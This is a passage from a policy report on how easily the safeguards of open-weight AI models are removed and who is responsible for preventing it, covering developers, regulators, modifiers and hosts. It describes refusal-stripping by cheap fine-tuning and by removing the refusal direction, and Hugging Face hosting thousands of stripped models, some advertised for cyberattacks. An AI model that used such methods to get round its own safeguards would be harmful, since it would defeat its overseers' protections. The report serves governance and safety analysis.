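Casper and colleagues surveyed the reports that came with widely used models. On October 15, 2025, they took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads that had released foundation models that year, and chose each one's most downloaded model. The list included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and gpt-oss.

| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it, out of 10 |
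|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Tracing modified copies | 0 |

The count of six in the first row is generous, because two of the mentions ran to three sentences or fewer, and some of the longer ones described later safety training instead of filtering the pretraining text. The researchers also checked image and video generators that people commonly use for deepfakes. Documents for two of these generators mentioned choosing data for safety, but no generator's documents mentioned tampering evaluations.

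The survey counts what developers reported. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing, and they didn't judge how good the reported work was. They offer three possible explanations for why developers didn't mention these techniques: they aren't using them, they use them without reporting it, or effective techniques don't yet exist. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, given how badly the published defences did in retests. It is less plausible for tampering evaluations, because outside researchers have repeatedly run those on small models at low cost, and developers could have done the same.

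If a developer doesn't report how its model behaves after modification, outsiders are less able to test this themselves when the model is very large. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion weights on one machine with eight high-end GPUs. Amazon lists Ergo at 598 billion weights, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion. Dombrowski and colleagues think storing the weights less precisely could extend the toolkit past a trillion, but the developer is still much better placed to test models of this size.

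#### Late 2026

The survey ends in October 2025, so it doesn't cover what the makers of newer models have done. Inkling is one newer model that clearly belongs with gpt-oss.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training corpus and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want its public weights to push hacking ability beyond what the best existing models could already do. It also measured the model's ability to write exploits. Its disclosure is more specific than most because the company named a dangerous ability and described an attempt to reduce it.

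Tests that show a model's hacking ability has been reduced do not show whether it would stay reduced after further training. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as built on the same base as Kimi K3 and different mainly in its later training. If that is right, the new model may have kept much of what K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, and a little further training might bring it back. The coding skills that Moonshot preserved could also help an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the company's claim that the model rivals top American ones at coding. A tampering evaluation could test this risk by fine-tuning the model on security work and measuring how quickly its exploit-writing improved. It is unclear whether Moonshot ran one.

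It is also unclear whether Amazon did so for Ergo. Amazon's safety framework requires risk assessments before deployment, so the company may well have tested the model for dangerous abilities. A useful assessment would have to include fine-tuned copies, because Amazon promotes the open weights partly as a way for customers to adapt Ergo to their own data.

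## What release policy assumed about safeguards

Qi and colleagues ended their 2023 paper on fine-tuning attacks by complaining that discussions of regulation had largely concentrated on frontier models that were "unmodifiable by adversaries". If they were right, policymakers were relying on refusals that anyone could remove by fine-tuning the model on ten examples.

The policy documents of 2023 to 2025 only partly support this. Some of their writers overlooked modification or mentioned only its benefits. Others predicted that people would remove safeguards, and many of them judged open release instead by how much danger a new model would add to what was already available.

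### A licence before release

Qi and colleagues gave one example, a framework for an AI law from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The framework, which Blumenthal's office published in September 2023, would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, "pre-deployment testing", data governance and incident reporting. The framework does not mention fine-tuning, open weights or modified copies.

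The framework's example of an advanced model was GPT-4, which helps explain the omission. GPT-4 was closed, and customers could not yet generally fine-tune it, so people used much the same model that OpenAI had tested. That isn't true of a model that anyone can download and retrain. The framework was only a short outline, so the senators may have left such details for later.

In February 2023, Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days somebody had put it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That June, US senators warned Mark Zuckerberg in a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) that such models, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors". They also complained that LLaMA would write a scam message that ChatGPT refused to, and asked what Meta had done in training "to ensure that the model could not be abused after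 it was released".

The senators therefore understood that Meta could not take the model back, but their question implied that better training might have made the leaked copies safe. LLaMA had no safety training, so the leak gave the senators no example of anyone removing it.

### Why nobody can recall a release

After publishing a model's weights, a company can offer a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report that even if a hosting site deletes its copy, people who have already downloaded the model can keep sharing theirs. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which is designed so that no single party controls what people share.

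The developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so mistakes in testing before release are more serious, and safeguards have to withstand attacks invented years later. As NTIA pointed out, the developer also can't see who uses the model.

NTIA did identify one limit on the spread of copies, which is that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal request to take them down has some chance of working. This matters more now than in 2024, because the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights and few people can run them at home. Pressure on data centres could make such a model harder to use, but it would not retrieve the copies.

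### Meta's guide and licence

Meta gave the chat versions of Llama 2 extensive safety training and released them for commercial use in July 2023. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), which advises people building products with these models, says that fine-tuning a model for a product "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations". Meta did not warn that fine-tuning could also damage the safety training already in the model. It warned developers that people might subvert their safeguards, but only in a passage about what users type into a model.

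Meta did advise developers to check a fine-tuned model against safety benchmarks and have people try to make it misbehave. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that accompanied the release, also acknowledged that Meta's tests "could not" cover all scenarios and asked developers to run their own. A company that followed this advice thoroughly would probably have noticed the kind of accidental damage that Qi and colleagues reported three months later. But a company with a harmless dataset had little reason to look for it, since Meta had said that fine-tuning added safety.

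Meta relied on its terms to guard against deliberate misuse. The licence on its download page required users to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy", and the guide gave an email address for reporting violations. These terms might deter a business with a reputation to protect, but they don't stop an anonymous user. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang), a report on an April 2024 workshop, said that such licences may have little practical effect because they are hard to enforce. Qi and colleagues suggested that a licence could require each fine-tuned version to pass set safety checks before release, but accepted that this would be difficult to enforce against adversaries.

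Meta also published the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, and recommended in the guide that people who used it add their own. Someone who wanted a Llama 2 model without refusals could start from that version, although it was less convenient than a chat model. Meta's safety training therefore makes more sense as protection for ordinary users of ordinary products than as an attempt to stop attackers, and the missing warning about accidental damage was a serious gap in that protection.

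Meta was still relying on its terms a year later. It had safety-tuned Llama 3.1 only for certain languages, but said in its guide to the model that developers could fine-tune it for others if they followed the licence and the use policy.

### The exchange at the Senate forum

On September 13, 2023, more than two-thirds of US senators attended a closed meeting on AI. In his prepared speech for the meeting, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) said that Meta could build safeguards into its open models. He listed careful selection of training data, testing, "fine-tuning the models for alignment", and filters that cloud companies would add to the systems "most people will actually use".

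Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, then said that his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the resulting model had given instructions for developing a biological weapon. According to two anonymous people familiar with the meeting, cited by the Press Herald, Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

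The cost was plausible, since Lermen and colleagues soon removed the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. The instructions are harder to judge because the newspaper gave no sign that an expert had checked them. Two months earlier, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had told a Senate committee that AI tools might greatly accelerate biological weapons work within two to three years if progress continued. That suggests he didn't think the models of 2023 could do this.

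By this account, Zuckerberg did not dispute that Harris's team had removed the safeguards, but argued that this made little difference because the information was already public. That answer would apply equally to a model with no safeguards, though his speech had defended open release partly by pointing to them.

### Policies that expected removal

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on October 30, less than seven weeks after the forum. It defined dual-use foundation models as models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed very well at tasks that seriously threatened security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", so a company could not take a model out of the category by training it to refuse.

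The drafters seem to have chosen these words with fine-tuning in mind. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre wrote of the phrase about easy modification that companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but such safeguards "can be easily trained away, hence the inclusion of this clause". Elsewhere the order listed "the removal of safeguards within the model" among the substantial security risks of publishing weights. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on those risks and report back, which led to NTIA's report.

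The order's requirements were much weaker than its definition. Companies had to report their safety test results to the government, along with any measures they had taken to improve those results. Refusal training is such a measure, but the order did not explicitly require a company to repeat the tests after removing it, though later guidance from the US standards agency could have required this. Scharre also noted that companies did not need approval before releasing a model. The reporting rules applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times the leaked estimate for GPT-4. Officials had set the threshold to cover future models but not existing ones, so the rules did not apply to Llama 2.

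In September 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, went further. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, they argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, partly because people could disable their safeguards. They wanted developers to consider before release how someone might fine-tune a model for misuse. They also proposed alternatives that would preserve some of the benefits of openness, such as releasing a model in stages or giving outside researchers controlled access.

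California's legislature came closest to putting this into law. Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent the models, and modified copies of them, from causing critical harms such as mass casualties. Developers would also have had to describe how their testing dealt with changes people might make after training. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using a very large amount of computing, would have become responsible for the new version as its developer. Below that level, the original developer would still have had duties concerning the modified copy.

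The attacks described earlier mostly cost less than a few hundred dollars to carry out, far below the $10 million line, so a developer would have kept its duties even if somebody else had done the fine-tuning. The bill also took account of the fact that a release cannot be undone, because its shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

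### The marginal-risk argument

Zuckerberg's answer to Harris was an informal version of an argument that researchers soon developed in more detail. NTIA quotes Bommasani and colleagues as telling it to consider how far open models "increase risk relative to closed foundation models or preexisting technologies like search engines". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first names a specific threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.

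As a case for allowing a release, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A release increases risk only if it lets people do harm that they could not do before, or makes that harm easier.
2. People can already get much of the same help from websites, books and other models.
3. Defences outside the model stop some of the remaining harm. A spam filter can block a fraudulent email no matter who or what wrote it.
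4. Publishing weights has benefits, including independent research, competition and the ability to process private data locally, and a restriction would give some of these up.
5. A government should therefore restrict a release only if there is good evidence that the added risk outweighs the benefits.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second depends on the threat and the date. A model can combine facts that a web search may also turn up, adapt them to someone's equipment and explain why an attempt failed. The argument that the information is already online was stronger for a chatbot in 2023 than it would be for a model that writes working exploits. The third is also stronger for some threats than for others. Email providers can update a spam filter quickly, but the owners of old hospital computers may take years to install a security fix.

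The fifth premise, the most disputable, determines who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Given that gap, a government will allow a release if it requires proof of danger, but not if it requires proof of safety. Because nobody can recall released weights, waiting for more evidence after release is riskier than with a hosted model.

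None of the five premises says anything about refusals. Let *E* be everything that people can already use, *R* the level of risk, and *m*′ the new model after somebody has removed its safeguards. The marginal risk is then

$$\Delta R = R(E \cup \{m'\}) - R(E)$$

If Δ*R* is small even for the stripped model, a developer can justify the release without claiming that the model's safeguards will last. OpenAI made a similar argument for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines later did for Inkling. Tamper resistance matters when Δ*R* would be acceptable for the original model but is large for the stripped one.

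Earlier open-weight models belong in *E* without their refusals, because people can remove those too. Closed models belong in it as the public can use them, with the company's filters and monitoring in place. An analyst who assumed that anyone could get a closed model's full abilities would underestimate the danger of a new open-weight model. Closed models' safeguards can fail too, and NTIA cited Zhan and colleagues' removal of GPT-4's refusals as an example.

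#### How NTIA used it

NTIA began from the fact that people could remove safeguards by fine-tuning and share the result. It then counted a risk as marginal only if it passed three tests:

- The risk had to be greater with widely available weights than with closed ones.
- It had to be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition.
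- It had to come from future releases, over and above the open-weight models already in circulation.

The third test went beyond the definition that Bommasani and colleagues had submitted, which named closed models and older technologies but not earlier open-weight models. NTIA went further because a restriction can still affect an unreleased model but can do little about one that thousands of people have downloaded.

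NTIA also warned that its approach did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model "as long as other equally unsafe systems already exist". This is hard to reconcile with the third test, under which a model exactly as dangerous as its predecessors adds no marginal risk. The two are compatible only if the test measures what a restriction would achieve and leaves open whether the model is safe, in which case a developer would be wrong to cite low marginal risk as proof of safety.

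NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet. It recognised that this position had a serious weakness, because evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". Worst-case tests before release, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, can partly solve this problem, and regulators can also study closed models in the months before open-weight ones catch up.

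The public comments had overwhelmingly favoured the marginal-risk approach. Its supporters included Meta, Microsoft and GitHub, which had commercial reasons to support it, but also groups without an obvious stake, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Some commenters went further than NTIA. Databricks, a software company, said that open weights "should be allowed, even at the frontier level".

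### When each release raises the baseline

The third test has an awkward consequence. Once a developer publishes a model, it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. If *R*ₖ is the level of risk after release *k*, the marginal risks of *n* releases add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(R_k - R_{k-1}) = R_n - R_0$$

Suppose a regulator scores risk from 0 to 100 and allows any release that adds less than 5 points. Ten releases that add 4 points each would all pass, but together they would add 40. The regulator would have blocked a single release that added that much.

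The problem is worse because released weights cannot be recalled, so the open-weight part of the baseline almost never falls. It may even rise between releases as fine-tuning methods improve.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that if a rival has already published an equally capable model, one company's decision to hold back will prevent very little harm and will deprive its own users of a useful product. Defences may also have improved, so an ability that was dangerous last year may matter less today. This reply is stronger for a single developer than for a government, which can influence a series of releases. If two developers each expect the other to publish soon, it also gives both an excuse to go first.

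A regulator could avoid the problem by measuring every release against a baseline from a fixed date, or by capping what a model with its safeguards removed may do, regardless of its competitors. Either rule would eventually block some releases that add almost nothing to the risk at the time. Srikumar and colleagues suggested putting more effort into protection outside the models, since deliberate misuse, including the removal of safeguards, may call for investment in public safety and preparedness. Biosecurity measures, for example, would help no matter how an attacker got the information. Such measures slow the growth of risk only if they keep pace with the releases.

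### Which policies relied on lasting safeguards

| Policy | What it assumed about safeguards after release |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 2 guide and licence, 2023 | Assumed that they would largely survive honest fine-tuning; relied on terms of use against misuse |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, 2023 | Ignored the question |
| GovAI's report, 2023 | Expected people to remove them, and proposed withholding some models |
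| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Expected people to remove them, but did not require lasting ones |
| NTIA's report, 2024 | Expected people to remove them, and judged releases by marginal risk |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Expected people to modify models, and gave the original developer duties for most modified copies |

Qi and colleagues' criticism fairly described the licensing framework they cited and, with some qualification, Meta's guide. It was less true of policy as a whole by the end of October 2023, and it doesn't describe the main US documents of 2024. Those documents acknowledged that safeguards could be removed, but differed on whether this was a reason to withhold models, to hold developers responsible for modified copies, or to wait for evidence of added harm.

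Neither of the two official measures that might have required developers to act on this knowledge survived. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and President Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying an advanced model until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Like their framework two years earlier, the bill put the decisive check before deployment. For an open-weight model, that check would be of little use unless the testers also tried to remove the model's safeguards.

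## Who is responsible for tamper resistance

In late 2026, responsibility for making a model's safeguards last is divided among the upstream developer (the organisation that trained and released the original model), the downstream modifiers who change it, the companies that host or sell the modified models, and the researchers who try to make safeguards harder to remove. The law puts most of its duties on upstream developers, who have a great deal of control over a model before they publish its weights but very little afterwards.

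### Upstream developers

A developer chooses what a model learns, how thoroughly to test it and whether to publish the weights. The UK AI Security Institute thinks two of the most important safeguards for open-weight models are careful selection of training data and full-access audits, in which testers can modify the model to see how dangerous it could become. Both are most useful before release. Afterwards, a developer can still stop offering downloads, which may slow the model's spread.

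#### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from these duties. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, and it gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. This is probably the closest thing to a duty of tamper resistance in the rules now in force.

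The code does not specify how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard should survive. If regulators read it strictly, the developer of an open-weight model could not rely on refusal training, because nobody has yet made refusals that survive a determined attack. The developer would have to show that the model was acceptably safe without refusals, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code has the more modest aim of encouraging developers of open-weight models to concentrate on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because these models are hard to monitor after release. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under this part of the Act since August 2026, so its decisions may eventually settle how much resistance is enough.

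#### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The reporting requirement covers the developer's own modifications, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly require developers to test what happens when other people remove the safeguards. This makes it weaker on this point than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. However, a company that promised such tests in its framework would have to carry them out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

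#### The federal review and the White House accord

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary federal programme for reviewing powerful models before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but the government could not block a launch.

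*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) criticised the programme that August for apparently excluding open-weight models. Eight days earlier, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) had reported the exclusion, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The evidence for it is strong but all second-hand. The accounts differ on the exemption's scope. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies, while MacCarthy took it to include Chinese models too.

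Few people could check, because the White House had shown the framework only to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations had asked for the framework's publication by September 9.

MacCarthy gives an example of what the exclusion could mean. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing the weights would exempt the newer model from the review, even though Meta could not then recall it if something went wrong.

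The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29 doesn't appear to have changed this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight, none of them legally required: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The signatories include Meta, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, which have all published open-weight models, so an auditor could decide to examine copies without safeguards. But Mascellino describes no requirement that the auditor do so, or that the government's review cover open-weight models. Amazon, Moonshot and Z.ai did not sign.

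The details may still change. According to Mascellino, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and those could cover modified models.

#### What developers gain and lose

Developers have little financial reason to go beyond these rules. Casper and colleagues describe the science of managing open-weight risks as a collective good, which means that its benefits go largely to people who did not pay for it. Let *c* be the cost of a safeguard to the developer, *H* the expected harm it would prevent and *s* the share of that harm that the developer would otherwise pay for. Society gains from the safeguard if *H* > *c*, but the developer gains only if

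$$sH > c$$

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million in research and lost sales and prevents $20 million of expected harm, a tenth of which the developer would have paid for through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The developer would be spending $5 million to save $2 million, so it has no commercial reason to add the safeguard, even though society as a whole would be $15 million better off. A law can change this by raising *s*, the share of the harm that the developer pays for, through liability or fines, or by requiring the safeguard. Casper and colleagues also think safety work is partly in open-weight developers' own interest, because it could help them avoid a public backlash.

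Developers have behaved about as one would expect given these incentives. Only one of the ten organisations in Casper and colleagues' survey reported a tampering evaluation. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

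### Downstream modifiers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes another organisation's model as a downstream developer. This includes individuals, university researchers, start-ups, multinationals and criminals. There appear to be thousands of them, and the number is growing quickly. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late that year.

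Someone who modifies a model and has its weights controls that copy completely, and is often the only party who could test the final version before people use it. An honest business wants a product that won't embarrass it, but may not realise that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. It also knows less than the original developer about how the model works and what safety training it had.

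#### The one-third threshold

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. A common estimate of training compute is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change *N*, so the modification's share of the original compute is roughly a ratio of tokens:

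$$\frac{C_{\text{mod}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} \approx \frac{6\,N D_{\text{mod}}}{6\,N D_{\text{orig}}} = \frac{D_{\text{mod}}}{D_{\text{orig}}}$$

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 550 billion tokens, so a modifier would reach the threshold after fine-tuning one of them on about 183 billion. The first two rows below assume 500 tokens per example and five epochs.

| Fine-tuning run | Tokens | How many times larger the threshold is |
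|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 25,000 | 7.3 million |
| 100 harmful examples | 250,000 | 730,000 |
| The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* | About 300 million | 610 |

The last attack was meant to teach a model a whole field of missing knowledge, yet it used less than a six-hundredth of the computing that would bring the attacker under the rule. Removing the refusal direction would use even less, because it takes no gradient training. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model needed, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk. No refusal-removing run described so far would come near that threshold either.

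Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected very few of those who modify a model to have a model provider's duties under the AI Act. A business without those duties may still be subject to other parts of the Act because of how it uses its modified model, such as to screen job applicants.

The threshold makes more sense for people who add abilities to a model, since someone who uses a third as much compute as the original training has more or less built a new model. Even then, it misses a lot, because compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification has made a model. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving finished models. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

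#### Regulating the modifier or the developer

One of the three approaches Williams and colleagues compare is for a government to regulate modifiers directly. It could then act directly against anyone who strips a model's safeguards, rather than through the upstream developer. Honest businesses would also know what to check if their duties were clear. But a regulator would have to supervise a large and varied group, including small companies that couldn't afford to comply and others that would break the rules and hope not to get caught. Some modifiers couldn't comply even if they tried, because they wouldn't notice the damage or would lack the access to repair it.

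Alternatively, the government could make upstream developers deal with the risks of modification. A developer might have to check who its fine-tuning customers are, restrict what they can change, or leave a margin in its safety assessments for improvements that others might make. Many developers already do some of this. But Williams and colleagues accept that many such duties would be impractical for open models. Developers of closed models might respond by banning all modifications or monitoring customers intrusively. If a ban on training with dangerous data covered only upstream developers, a company could avoid it by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

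The lightest approach is to rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law, without new regulation. Guidance is quick to issue and lets a government test a requirement before making it compulsory. However, the people most likely to misuse a model are especially unlikely to follow the guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance. When a government regulates upstream developers, they want it to make those developers consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and add safeguards where feasible. Modifiers would get duties of their own only if modified models went on to cause enough harm. In that case, Williams and colleagues suggest that the law should cover a modifier if the original model was already regulated and at least one of these was true:

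- The modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly.
- The modifier had other reasons to believe that the change could have made the risk unacceptable, such as an explicit warning from the upstream developer.

A modifier who met the test would have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that effective measures were in place to control it.

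This test depends on what the modifier did to the safeguards, so it could cover a five-step run that falls below the one-third threshold. A security company that removed refusals to study malware would have to register, and could probably satisfy the regulator by keeping the model in a restricted environment. A business that damaged refusals with harmless data would not have to register as long as it didn't know about the damage. This gives the business a reason not to test its model, though a clear warning from the upstream developer would make it harder to claim ignorance. An anonymous person who uploaded a stripped model would meet the test but would be unlikely to register.

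Another problem with the recommendation to wait for evidence of harm is that clear evidence could take a long time to appear, even if models stripped of their safety training were causing serious damage. Williams and colleagues found verified examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. News reports also tend to describe the misuse without establishing whether anyone had modified the model.

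#### Who pays when refusals fail

In 2023, Qi and colleagues imagined a chatbot fine-tuned as a study aid for high-school students. If it gave a student dangerous instructions and the student got hurt, there would be a gap in liability, because neither the upstream developer nor the business that fine-tuned the model intended harm, and each would have some grounds for blaming the other. The developer could point out that the model refused such requests when the company released it. The business could reply that it used only harmless lessons and trusted the original safety training.

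Tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm, generally expects everyone to take reasonable care. Williams and colleagues think modifiers may foresee some risks more easily than upstream developers, because modifiers know what they have built the model for. After several years of published research on accidental damage to safety training, a business that never tested its fine-tuned chatbot would have a weaker excuse now than in 2023. The upstream developer's liability might depend on whether it had warned customers and given them a way to test the fine-tuned model. A contract could also shift the cost, for example by making the customer cover any claims against the developer.

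The student's family would have to prove that one of the companies had been careless and that its carelessness had caused the injury. They would know much less than either company about how the model worked or what fine-tuning had changed. Legislators could help by having courts presume a company responsible unless it showed otherwise. This is one of several reforms that Williams and colleagues mention but don't analyse in detail. Government guidance could also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, even if it isn't legally binding.

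Victims can get compensation only if they can find the defendant and the defendant can afford to pay. Liability is therefore a promising way to make businesses test their products, but it does much less about anonymous accounts that release models with the safety training removed.

### Hosts and sellers

People who want a model without refusals can usually download one that somebody else has modified. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the hosting site had carried more than 6,500 models that July with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The count depends on uploaders' labels, so it leaves out stripped models without such tags and may include some that still refuse many requests.

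A host can remove a model, restrict who downloads it or suspend the account that uploaded it. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that has lost its refusals will help with these tasks, but the person who modified it may not have designed it for them.

According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary, uploaders must also take steps in advance to reduce the risk that people will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can moderate other models case by case as new risks appear, but ConductAtlas found no stated criteria for these decisions. Hugging Face's terms therefore allow it to remove almost any model stripped of its safety training, but it has not committed to removing most of them.

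Hugging Face has been inconsistent about removing models stripped of their safeguards. In early October, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. Another stripped version from the same account stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. When Stokel-Walker wrote, other accounts were still openly advertising models for attacks, and Hugging Face didn't answer his question about why it had removed one model and left the others.

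#### Whether hosts should remove stripped models

A determined criminal can remove refusals without a host's help. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there was still a gap between doing this and offering the results to everyone. The computing may cost only a few dollars, but the work also takes some skill, and modifying a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes hardware that most people don't have.

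Others point to legitimate uses. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into an "answering machine". Arditi, whose work with colleagues on the refusal direction underlies many of these models, reported feeling "a bit torn". Researchers use stripped models to study how refusal works and to estimate the worst harm a release could cause, so a complete ban would hinder some of the safety research described earlier.

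A host would also have trouble enforcing a ban. Casper and colleagues say that platforms struggle to identify and remove models that break their policies, given how many there are. A refusal test wouldn't be enough to identify banned models, since a base model that never had safety training may also comply with harmful requests. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with other models' weights, but doing this across all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Developers can also put a watermark (a hidden identifying pattern) in the weights, but common modifications such as fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable.

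Payment processors can push a site to ban models, but users may just move them to another site. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Its users then organised to preserve the models by copying them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The harm from these tools is much easier to identify than the harm from a general text model, so the lack of moderation is harder to excuse.

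#### The law and the money

Hosts have few legal duties specific to models stripped of their safety training. A platform may have to remove illegal material once someone reports it, but a text model isn't illegal merely because it doesn't refuse harmful requests. Williams and colleagues left to later research the question of whether hosts need separate regulation.

MacCarthy would go much further and ban models that fail a government safety assessment. MacCarthy answers the objection that nobody can recall published weights by arguing that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban could reach. Ordinary companies would then find banned models about as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. MacCarthy admits that the ban would not easily reach foreign services, and proposes cooperating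 with China to deal with them.

The argument is strongest for the largest models, which few people can run at home, and weaker for a model that fits on one computer, especially if people have already shared copies privately. It also depends on the government assessing open-weight models, which the current voluntary programme apparently doesn't do.

A host's commercial interests also make a strict policy less likely. Hugging Face attracts users by carrying a wide range of models, and checking them all would cost money. It now belongs to Nvidia, which makes chips that people use to run the models. According to MacCarthy, open models were excluded from the federal review partly because Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned in their defence. Nvidia benefits when more people run their own models, though it also has a reputation to protect and has signed the White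 House accord.

### Researchers and public institutes

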